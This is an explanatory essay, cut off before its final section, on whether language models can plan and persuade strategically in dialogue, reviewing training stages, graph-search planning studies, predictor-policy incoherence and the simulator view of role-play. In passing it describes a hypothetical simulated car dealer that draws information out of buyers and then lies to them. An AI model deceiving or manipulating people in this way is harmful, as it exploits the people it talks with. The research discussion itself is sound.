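# Whether pretrained language models can plan and exert strategic influence in dialogue

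## Plausible replies, strategic replies and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train these models on enormous collections of human writing, then usually train them further to act as conversational assistants. The resulting systems can converse fluently, but researchers disagree about whether the training also equips them for strategic influence. Strategic influence means choosing an utterance for its expected effect on the other person's later beliefs or actions, in order to reach an outcome.

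Suppose a fundraiser for a children's charity is chatting online with a stranger who has heard of the charity and wants to know more. The fundraiser might describe the charity's work and ask for a donation. This is a plausible reply, meaning one that a human speaker might well give in that context, whether or not it advances a goal. The fundraiser might instead ask whether the stranger has children. The question itself won't persuade anyone to donate, but the answer helps the fundraiser choose an appeal for the next turn. If the stranger is a parent, for example, the fundraiser can talk about what other parents are going through.

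*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar exchange from an online experiment in which a chatbot asked 790 people to donate to Save the Children. The chatbot asked one user about children, learned that the user had two, and went on to say that it was not sure what it would do if it were raising its own kids in Syria. The user offered $1 and then, when the chatbot asked for more, $2. The chatbot was following an agenda that the researchers had written in advance, with questions first and then appeals in a fixed order, so it would have made the appeals whatever the user had said about children. Without that information, the transcript looks like evidence of planning. A transcript alone therefore cannot settle whether influence was strategic, because the same question can come from a plan or a script, and the transcript doesn't show how the speaker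 selected it.

### What each stage of training rewards

For a language model, selection depends on training, and training comes in stages that reward different things.

Language model training begins with next-token pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a text, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The procedure rewards only matching the text, so a sales pitch that failed counts as much per token as one that worked.

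A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, whether or not that answers a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some boilerplate about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

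Imitation fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, keeps the token-by-token objective but narrows the data to a chosen set of example dialogues. Training on requests paired with good answers makes the model better at following requests, and is the usual first step towards the instruction-tuned models that people use as assistants. A model trained on fundraising chats learns to write like the fundraisers in them, including the unskilled ones. Because the training rewards resemblance to the examples, the result depends heavily on who is in the data.

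In single-turn reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole reply, a scoring system rates it, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Lambert stresses that RLHF, unlike imitation, works at the level of the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid. The episode ends with the reply, and the next prompt comes from a dataset, unaffected by what the model wrote. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) explains that the simplest way to fit a dialogue into this scheme is to train on its last turn and supply the earlier conversation as context. The model then learns to take account of what people have already said, but what they say after its reply plays no part in its training.

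If a rater prefers a good question to a premature answer, single-turn training rewards the question, but that reward depends on the rater's guess about where the question will lead. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, think this is hard to guess without seeing how the user reacts and how the chatbot uses that reaction. One of their examples is a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks bad by itself but may be good as part of a strategy to raise the final price.

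Multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcome of a whole conversation, such as a donation, a sale price or a judge's preference for that conversation over another, and assigns credit to the earlier turns that led to it. The model can train on new conversations, often with a simulated partner (a language model prompted to play the donor or the buyer). In offline reinforcement learning, it trains on a fixed set of recorded or synthetic dialogues. Of the four kinds of training, only this one has a reward that depends directly on what the other person does.

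Few real models are the product of a single training stage. Lambert describes the leading systems of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, and the newer recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A result about "language models" from 2022 or 2023 usually concerns models trained with a simpler recipe, and interpreting it depends on knowing which recipe was used.

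### Dialogue as a decision process

The difference between these rewards becomes exact once dialogue is written as a sequence of decisions. The state is the conversation so far. The action is the speaker's next utterance. The transition is the partner's reply, which joins the utterance at the end of the conversation and so makes the next state. The reward is a number that arrives with the final outcome: 1 if the stranger donates, say, and 0 if not. (Some researchers count each token as an action, which changes the bookkeeping more than the idea.)

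A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each utterance *a* after a given conversation *s*:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(\text{next utterance} = a \mid \text{conversation so far} = s)$$

Every language model is a policy in this sense, including a pretrained-only model. Having a policy does not imply having a goal.

The long-run value of a state is the total reward that a speaker can expect from there on by following the policy to the end of the conversation:

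$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward *t* turns from now, *T* is the last turn, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for a donation and γ is 1, the value is the probability that the conversation ends in a donation.

The state does not include everything that affects the outcome. The stranger's income, family and mood affect every reply, but the speaker cannot see them. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) treats such facts as hidden parameters of the decision process and uses this to explain why gathering information matters. A question earns no reward in the turn where the speaker asks it, but it brings hidden information into the conversation, and the speaker can use it later.

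Now put invented numbers on the charity appeal. A direct request succeeds 30% of the time. A question followed by a request tailored to the answer succeeds 50% of the time. In the recorded dialogues 80% of speakers ask directly and 20% begin with the question. A model that imitates those speakers faithfully does the same, and its success rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.34$$

A planner compares the two values, 0.30 and 0.50, and always begins with the question. It succeeds 50% of the time.

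A model that always gave the most likely reply would ask directly every time and succeed 30% of the time, less often than the imitator. A model rewarded only for a donation in the very next turn would do the same, because the question earns nothing in that turn. Imitating only the conversations that ended in a donation raises the success rate slightly, from 34% to about 36%, because direct requests still account for about 71% of those conversations (0.24 of 0.34). If the question delays the donation by one turn, the planner still prefers it only when 0.5γ exceeds 0.3, or γ is above 0.6.

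The planner's advantage of 16 points is the share of speakers who choose the worse opening, 0.8, times how much worse that opening does, 0.20. Either factor could be small in practice. If all the recorded speakers had asked the question, imitation would have been enough. In *Social Influence Dialogue Systems*, Chawla, Shi and colleagues (2022) argue that the first factor is large because the average person is a poor strategist in persuasion and negotiation. They conclude that supervised training on data from such speakers is "fundamentally insufficient" for building systems that influence people.

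The second factor is harder to determine. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter*, used three language models to label the persuaders' turns in 1,017 human dialogues from the corpus that *Persuasion for Good* (2019) introduced. In each dialogue, one online worker tries to talk another into donating to Save the Children. People donated in 53.6% of the dialogues, and knowing which broad categories of strategy a persuader had used gave almost no help in predicting which dialogues ended in a donation (a pseudo R² of about 0.015, where 0 means no help). Some individual strategies did show gaps as wide as the invented one. Dialogues with an appeal to guilt ended in a donation 32.7% of the time, against 56.0% for the rest. Dialogues with reciprocity, such as an offer to match the gift, ended in one 72.2% of the time, against 52.2% for the rest.

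Those gaps are correlations, and causation may run the other way. A persuader may turn to guilt because the other person is already resisting, or offer to match a gift because the person seems likely to agree. The labels also record whether a strategy occurred, but not whether a question made a later appeal more effective, which is the issue in the example. Shi and colleagues did assign questions at random, but the main effect on donations they report came from whether people thought the chatbot was human, and it was strongest when the chatbot asked personal questions. Planning may still be useful, but the 20-point difference between the openings only illustrates the arithmetic and should not be applied to real donors.

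### Ability, use and prompting

The imitator with its 34% must in some sense have the better strategy, since it asks the question and makes the tailored request in one conversation out of five. But "can the model do this?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

The ability raises three questions. The first is whether it is in the weights at all, so that some input would produce the behaviour. The second is whether the model uses it unprompted, when given only the role of fundraiser. The third is whether a prompt brings it out. For the imitator, the answers might be yes, seldom and yes. Suppose that describing the speaker as a veteran fundraiser raised the share of conversations that open with the question from 20% to 90%. Success would rise to 48%, nearly the planner's rate, without any change to the weights. Researchers use the term elicitation for bringing out an ability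 that a model already has, by prompting, sampling or light training.

There is evidence that language models do not always fully use their abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models block-building tasks and tested the component skills separately. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. The researchers scored each model by how far its performance rose from random choice towards the best that its measured skills would allow. Most fell short of that best, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The distinction between having an ability and using it also applies to persuasion, but these results are weak evidence of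 how large the shortfall is there today, because the tasks involved no persuasion and the newest model tested dates from early 2025.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model that fails consistently may be pursuing the goal but lack the skill to reach it. So a low donation rate also leaves open whether the model was trying to get donations.

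### The disputed claim

In a 2023 paper, Hong, Levine and Dragan argue that ordinary training falls short. They write that language models can "emulate the flow of a conversation" but "generally do not aim to accomplish a goal through conversing". Their example is a model prompted to act as a travel agent. It gives realistic answers that a person might well rate as helpful, but it guesses where it should ask, a sign that it is not trying to maximise the chance of an itinerary that suits the customer. They attribute this to training by imitation or by single-turn reinforcement learning, neither of which optimises the outcome of a whole conversation. The quoted claim comes from their introduction, where it motivates experiments comparing a prompted model with one trained by offline reinforcement learning, but Everitt and colleagues later cite it as a finding.

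The claim combines several claims that bear on different parts of the three questions. The claim that models do not aim at a goal in conversation concerns their default behavior. Hong and colleagues also make a claim about prompting: careful prompting does get models to ask questions, but the questions are verbose, overwhelming and not good at drawing out the right information. The strongest claim came a year later, when Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* that dialogue agents derived from language models are unable to carry out complex strategies, such as building rapport now to win an argument later, "by nature of their supervised training". This claim concerns what training can put into the weights, and evidence that establishes either of the weaker claims may not establish it.

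The opposing view is that much of the text in pretraining comes from people pursuing goals. On this view, a model that predicts such text well has already learned much of how people pursue goals, and a suitable prompt can get it to use that skill.

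## Why next-token prediction might not yield planning

A model could learn a lot about people who pursue goals without learning to choose its own next move to set up a later one. The three main arguments for expecting this concern what pretraining rewards, what it makes easy to learn, and what happens when a model that has learned to predict other people's moves has to make its own.

### Likelihood and success

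Pretraining makes the recorded text as probable as possible. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the objective for an opening text *p* and its continuation *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. No term in this sum depends on whether the fundraiser got the donation or the seller got the price.

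Pretraining therefore reproduces the speakers' habits, good or bad, as the imitator did in the charity example. Training would correct any drift towards the better opening as an error, and more data of the same kind only makes the model copy the habits more precisely.

Training a model to predict the next token does not rule out planning. By the chain rule of probability, a product of next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole texts. So for any speaker, however far-sighted, some next-token predictor writes exactly as that speaker does. A perfect predictor of a master negotiator would negotiate equally well, at least if it could see everything the negotiator saw, even though it was never rewarded for a good deal.

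Critics reply that real predictors make mistakes and these accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens contains at least one wrong token almost 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't think this is the main problem. The calculation assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor, and if it has, a procedure that checks the output and backtracks could recover the plan. The calculation also assumes that only one continuation is correct, which doesn't describe conversation well. A fundraiser can word a question in many ways, and can repair a clumsy one after seeing the reply.

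So we can infer from the objective how often a model will choose a strategy by default, but not whether it can work one out. To show that it can't, a critic has to explain why training would fail to produce an accurate predictor.

### A puzzle that requires looking ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan give a reason why next-token prediction might not yield planning, and demonstrate it with a small puzzle. The puzzle is a graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) with arrows between them, in which several arms of equal length lead away from a start node. Suppose the start is 5 and the arms are 5→8→2→7 and 5→3→9→4. The model receives all the arrows in random order, along with the start and a goal, say 7, and has to write out the path 5, 8, 2, 7.

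The only difficult step is the first one, from 5 to either 8 or 3. Nothing about those two nodes shows which is right, so the model has to find out where each arm ends. Working backwards from 7 is easy because only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and only 5 leads to 8.

During training, however, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts 2, its input already includes 8, so it only needs to look up the arrow that leaves 8. This shortcut predicts every later node without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

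Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn how the path depends on the goal. It can learn this only from predicting the first node, which provides very little training signal, because a model that has learned two of the three backward steps predicts that node no better than one that has learned none. If each of *l* steps could use any of *C* candidate operations, training has to find one combination among *C*ˡ without any signal that it is getting closer.

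The experiments fit this account. The researchers trained a small transformer (the network design behind most language models), the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design, each on 200,000 graphs. They then tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. Accuracy was 48% to 50% with two arms, about 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten, so the models were in effect picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end more than 95% of the time, wherever it led.

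Two changes to the training at least partly removed the failure. When the models had to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, accuracy on the same graphs rose above 95%. The other change, "teacherless" training, replaces the correct preceding tokens with dummy tokens, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. With teacherless training, GPT-2 Large solved four of six graph shapes with at least 97% accuracy and failed completely on the other two. The small transformer solved only the easiest shape, and Mamba solved none.

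A less drastic version of this remedy works better. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the correct preceding tokens but trained the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. At test time, the model still wrote one token at a time. Training it to predict two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy on a two-armed graph, where ordinary training stayed at 50%. On a standard logic problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, accuracy was 10% with next-token training and 87% with seven-token training. Some leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, already use such an objective, so criticism of strict next-token prediction may not fully apply to them.

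### What explains the failure

Later work has reproduced the result but questioned what it means. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, confirmed that small transformers fail, even when they only have to predict the first node and there is no shortcut to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same and take it as support for their explanation. In their view, the shortcut harms training by leaving the model with only this hard problem. In Frydenlund's experiments, the transformers succeeded on graphs with up to five arms when the question came before the graph and the arrows of each arm stayed in order.

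Success with that layout is weak evidence of path-finding because, as Frydenlund (2025) notes in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, a model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. The later experiments therefore shuffle the arrows fully again. Several modest changes still made the task learnable with teacher forcing. These included hiding some of the preceding tokens during training, naming any node on the correct arm as the goal so that some goals are close to the start, and mixing graphs of different sizes. The last two changes leave the teacher-forcing shortcut available, but the models still learned the task.

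According to Frydenlund, the successful changes all break the task into easier parts from which a model can build up the full solution. The original puzzle has no such parts, because every example has the same length and the goal is always at the end. None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew, so they are more useful as evidence against the proposed explanation of the failure than as a way to fix it.

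Frydenlund also suggests that the difficulty isn't planning. Some models in these experiments first had to list each arm's first node together with its last. They found the right nodes but mostly failed to pair them, even though pairing doesn't require choosing an arm. Frydenlund's interpretation seems too generous to the models, because tracing where a path leads is much of looking ahead, and a speaker who can't do it has no basis for choosing between paths.

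In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far ahead ordinary training can teach a model to look without easier examples to help. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and scored only the first node. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments have four steps, so the failures they reported begin at about this limit. Among larger models, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few worked examples in its prompt and its hidden reasoning turned off. These figures count any depth at which a model did detectably better than chance, which is a lenient standard.

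Models seem to have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Models trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps in tests, but those trained directly on six-step graphs never did better than guessing. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved twenty-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

Rearranging the training text can help too. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the same objective but copied a later stretch of the path into some training examples, just before the first choice. The resulting models reached 100% accuracy on short graphs with 20 arms without writing such a preview themselves, compared with 5% for models trained the ordinary way. On a longer graph they reached 91%, but only when they wrote a preview first.

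### From graphs to conversation

A similar shortcut exists in dialogue. Once a transcript shows that a stranger has two children, an appeal to parents is easy to predict, and a model can learn to predict it without learning why the fundraiser asked about children. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly conjecture that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a conflict from a backstory already on the page, but not to set up the conflict with the resolution in mind. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

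Most of the differences between the puzzle and conversation make the puzzle harder. Its node numbers are arbitrary, so a model that can't search can only guess. A fundraiser's question is a familiar move in its context, so a model can learn to ask it as often as people do without searching. Conversations also vary in length, so they include a mixture of easy and hard cases that the puzzle lacks.

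They also involve a choice at every turn, whereas the puzzle involves only one. Huang and colleagues tried graphs that branch at every node, which makes the shortcut useless. Ordinary next-token training then began to work and improved with more data and larger models, although multi-token training still did better in most settings. Some text already contains the kind of preview that Thankaraj and colleagues had to insert, as when a sales manual explains the purpose of a question before giving the exchange.

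Conversation is harder than graph search in one respect because a speaker has to anticipate a person whose reactions are uncertain, while a graph-search prompt contains all the relevant information. Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in natural text, and that warning applies whether models succeed or fail at it.

A narrower worry still applies to unfamiliar situations. A model can reproduce the right opening without looking ahead if people often use it. But if the right opening is unusual and its value depends on events several turns later, the model has to work it out, and the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that it can't work out very much before its first word. This limit applies to silent planning, so it need not apply to a system that can write out a plan before it replies.

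### When a predictor has to act

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) consider how well a model would act if it predicted its training data as well as any model could. A model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess, but they argue that it will usually play worse than the grandmaster.

Part of their explanation is hidden information, a problem they take from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues' *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). Suppose an expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. The records show the trades and the profits but not what the trader saw. A model trained on these records learns, correctly, that experts buy about as often as they sell and that every trade makes money. When the model itself trades, it buys or sells at random and loses half the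 time, yet it predicts a profit every time. This happens because the model's decision to buy looks the same in the text as an expert's, although only the expert's is evidence that the price will rise.

The equivalent in conversation might be an account manager who has read a client's file and opens by apologising for last month's late delivery. A model trained on such transcripts without the files may apologise to a client whose delivery was on time, then continue as if it had been late. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then builds on the guess.

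"Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models" introduces a problem that can arise even when no facts about the world are hidden. A player's move is evidence of how good the player is, and so of how well that player will do later. The paper calls the resulting failure predictor-policy incoherence and illustrates it with a card game.

A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds.

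Now train a model on players who choose every card at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play the two further diamonds they need. The other half start with a heart, and half of those win. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

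To make the model play to win, we ask it what a winning player would do. It starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time and a heart 2/3 of the time. After a diamond it always plays two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. Its success rate is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$$

This is better than the random players' 3/8, but the model chooses the best first card less often than they did. It avoids the diamond because random players usually waste it, even though the model itself would never waste it.

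In fundraising, the heart corresponds to a direct request that works half the time. The diamond corresponds to an opening question that always leads to a donation if the speaker follows it with two skilled moves, such as a fitting appeal and then a well-timed request, and never does otherwise. Most speakers get the follow-up wrong, so most successful transcripts begin with the direct request. A model prompted to write a successful conversation will usually begin that way too, even though it would have handled the follow-up perfectly.

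The effect depends on how often players fail to follow up a good opening, because asking for success makes an opening rarer only if it succeeds less often in the data than the alternative. If the random players had completed the three diamonds 3/4 of the time instead of 1/4, diamonds would make up 3/5 of the winning first cards. It also matters whether the text shows who is skilled. If some players in the data were recognisable experts who always played three diamonds, a prompt that identified the player as one of them would solve the problem. Douglas and colleagues accept this, and suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need such careful prompting, but they have not tested this.

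A larger model trained on the same data would not help. The figure of 1/3 is the true share among the winners, so a better predictor would only estimate it more exactly. The same goes for the trader, since no amount of computing power can recover information that the records leave out. In practice, larger models usually train on more varied text and may be better at recognising skilled speakers, but that improvement would come from information in the data about those speakers.

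### Retraining on the model's own actions

As a remedy, Douglas and colleagues propose letting the model play, retraining it on the games it wins, and repeating the process. In six games, the model that starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time will on average start two with a diamond and win both, and start four with a heart and win two. Half of the winning games then start with a diamond, so the retrained model starts with a diamond half the time. In general, each round of retraining changes the share of games that start with a diamond from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Douglas and colleagues give the first-card shares for the model before retraining, and the later figures follow from their definition of retraining.

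| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Retraining works because the games now come from a player who follows a diamond with two more, so the data reflect what a diamond is worth when the model is playing. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal strategy if prediction is perfect, the game has finite length, and the original model gives every move some chance. The last condition is needed because a move the model never tries can't appear in its successful games.

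Retraining also corrects the trader's false confidence, since a model trained on the results of its own trades learns that half of them lose. But it does not give the model the expert's information. In an experiment with simulated padlocks, experts knew all 15 parts of a code, while the model could learn only ten. Retraining cut the error in the model's estimate of how likely the lock was to open to about an eighth of its earlier size, but success rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

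The gain was larger in tic-tac-toe, where nothing is hidden. A small transformer first learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against a random opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining and to 0.83 after a second. Douglas and colleagues' measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a decrease only in the long run. They tested only tiny models on simple games and leave full-scale language models to later work.

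Is this reinforcement learning? Each round uses the ordinary imitation objective, which might suggest that it isn't. But the outcome decides which games the model imitates, and the model produces those games itself. A standard identity makes the connection exact. If *R* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{moves})\right]$$

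The left side is the change in the weights that raises the success rate fastest. The right side is the change that makes the moves in winning games more likely, averaged over the model's own games. So the first small step of training the model to imitate its own wins is a step of reinforcement learning. The dialogue version would count as multi-turn reinforcement learning because the result of the whole game changes how often the model makes its opening move, but a single round of imitating other people's successes would not count.

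The random players' records in the card game already show that three diamonds always win, so new games are not strictly necessary. An offline reinforcement learning method would choose the diamond from those records if it valued each card by the best moves that can follow it, rather than the average ones. This method would not help the trader, whose records contain no losing trades to learn from.

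Douglas and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may already reduce both problems, because it trains models on their own outputs. This is plausible within a single reply, where a model can learn that it is good at finishing the arguments it starts. But preference training usually covers only a single turn, so a model that asks a good question gets no evidence of how well it would have used the answer.

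## Why predicting human dialogue might require modelling goals

Fundraisers who wrote training text wanted donations, and that aim shaped what they wrote. A model that can work out a writer's aim will therefore predict the text better, even though pretraining doesn't reward the model for getting donations. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that this leads language models to learn something about people's goals as a by-product of predicting their words.

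### Inferring the writer from the text

Andreas describes writing as a process with hidden causes. A writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and then produces the words. The model sees only the words. If *z* stands for everything hidden about the writer, the best possible prediction of the next token is

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)\; p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n, z)$$

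The first factor is the probability of each kind of writer given the text so far, and the second is what that writer would write next. For example, if a writer claims that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor has to estimate what else a person with that belief would say.

The equation describes the ideal answer, and a network might approximate it without representing writers. So Andreas makes two empirical claims, that current models sometimes form rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models generate.

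Andreas first demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by one author, with no label to show who wrote it. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles.

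That is probably close to the best possible score. Suppose each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will still draw five statements from the same set one time in 16, and will then look one-sided. Even a perfect reader would therefore be right only 47 times out of 48, or 97.9% of the time. The representation also affected the output. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one kind of author, it wrote like that author 89% of the time.

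The evidence from real text is less clear-cut. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing it at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In a 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues, models represented the state of objects in a text, such as whether a beaker was empty. After the researchers changed the representation of a beaker to "empty", the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

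Of these experiments, one that Lin and colleagues published in 2022 comes closest to testing goals. They asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with a standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the change came from the kind of author the model had to imitate.

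This supports the idea that describing a speaker's goal can change what a model writes. It is weak evidence of planning, because the model can answer each question truthfully without preparing for a later one. One of Andreas's sample texts comes closer to strategic influence. A character called Syd eats a colleague's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that the colleague won't notice. But the model that wrote it, text-davinci-002, had already been trained to follow instructions, and describing a trick in a story is easier than carrying one out on someone who can respond.

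Andreas thinks the experiments show narrow aspects of belief and intention. He also doubts that a network can always work out which intention would serve a goal, because standard planning methods can search many branches for as long as necessary, but a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model might therefore recognise that a speaker wants a donation but fail to find the best way to get one.

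### Whose goal is it?

A model that can write as people with conflicting goals can't share all of those goals. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a model that has only been pretrained has no goals of its own. They call the model and the procedure that samples text from it a simulator, an idea they credit to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The characters it produces are called simulacra. A convincingly played character can appear to have goals, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

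On this account, a language model could produce a character who aims to accomplish a goal through conversation, even if Hong, Levine and Dragan are right that language models generally do not. The character's aims matter more than the model's to the person talking with it, because a buyer can lose as much money to a simulated salesman who cheats as to a real one.

Shanahan and colleagues imagine prompting a pretrained-only model to play a dishonest car dealer, a role that would require strategic skill. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer gets each of them to reveal what they know, then lies to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. This has the same structure as the fundraiser's question about children. The thought experiment shows what playing the dealer well would involve, but not whether any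 pretrained-only model can do it.

The account also gives reasons to expect uneven performance. A simulator produces the most plausible continuation whether or not it helps the character succeed, so if the context suggests a clumsy salesman, the sales pitch should be clumsy too. The character can also change during the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the opening prompt describes the role only briefly and that later dialogue adds to or overrides that description. For example, if a donor keeps joking, a determined fundraiser might become chatty.

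Their best-known illustration is the game of 20 questions, in which a person picks an object and sticks to it. They argue that a chatbot never picks an object and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the chatbot's last answer several times, it will sometimes name different objects, all of which fit the earlier answers.

A simulated fundraiser might likewise ask about children without having an appeal in mind. The question could still be strategic, since a good human fundraiser also waits for the answer before choosing an appeal. It counts as strategic if the expected usefulness of the answer influenced the choice to ask. If a task does require commitment, Shanahan and colleagues note that the model could solve the problem by writing down its object in a hidden monologue.

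They confine the argument to models that have only been pretrained. They say reinforcement learning may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters, so the account is less reliable for the assistants that most people use.

### Imitating a better speaker

If a model imitates whichever speaker the context suggests, its success depends on the speaker. In the charity example, direct requests succeed 30% of the time and opening questions 50%, and 20% of the conversations begin with the question. Suppose now that these all come from the same fifth of the speakers, who always ask first, while the others never do. If *q* is the probability, given the context, that the model is imitating someone who asks first, its success rate is

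$$0.30\,(1 - q) + 0.50\,q = 0.30 + 0.20\,q$$

With no information about the speaker, *q* is 0.2 and the model succeeds 34% of the time, as before. If the context indicates that the speaker always asks first, *q* is 1 and the model succeeds 50% of the time, as often as the planner, even though it is still only predicting what this speaker would say.

A less reliable marker gets part of the gain. Imagine that the words "senior fundraiser" appear above 90% of the conversations by people who ask first and 10% of the others. Then

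$$q = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

and the success rate is about 44%. This is still well above the 36% that comes from imitating only successful conversations. So it can be more useful to tell a model who is speaking than to tell it that the conversation went well.

The gain depends on the assumption that some people ask first and others don't. If every speaker asked first in a random 20% of conversations, no description of a speaker would change *q*, and the model would stay at 34%. Prompts of this kind work when something recognisable distinguishes the people who use a good strategy.

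Such signs may be hard to learn if experts are rare. Suppose only one speaker in 1,000 always asks first, and everyone else does so 20% of the time. A model that recognises the expert can raise the probability it assigns to the actual opening from 0.2 to 1, which improves its log-probability by about 1.6. Averaged over all conversations, the improvement is about 0.0016. Training rewards the distinction so weakly that a network of limited size may learn more common patterns instead.

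A transcript can also omit information that helped the expert succeed, such as the hesitation a fundraiser heard in a donor's voice. Douglas and colleagues described this hidden-information problem.

Even a perfect imitator isn't trained to do better than the best speaker in its data. If a third opening would succeed 70% of the time but nobody has ever used it, an accurate model gives it almost no probability. A model might still outperform two speakers by combining one's skill at asking questions with the other's skill at making appeals. A prompt describing a person with both skills could produce that combination. Pretraining doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't test whether the combination works on a donor.

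### Looking for plans inside the model

So far, this section has described what a good predictor would do. Researchers have also looked for plans in real models' activations, the numbers a network computes while producing each token.

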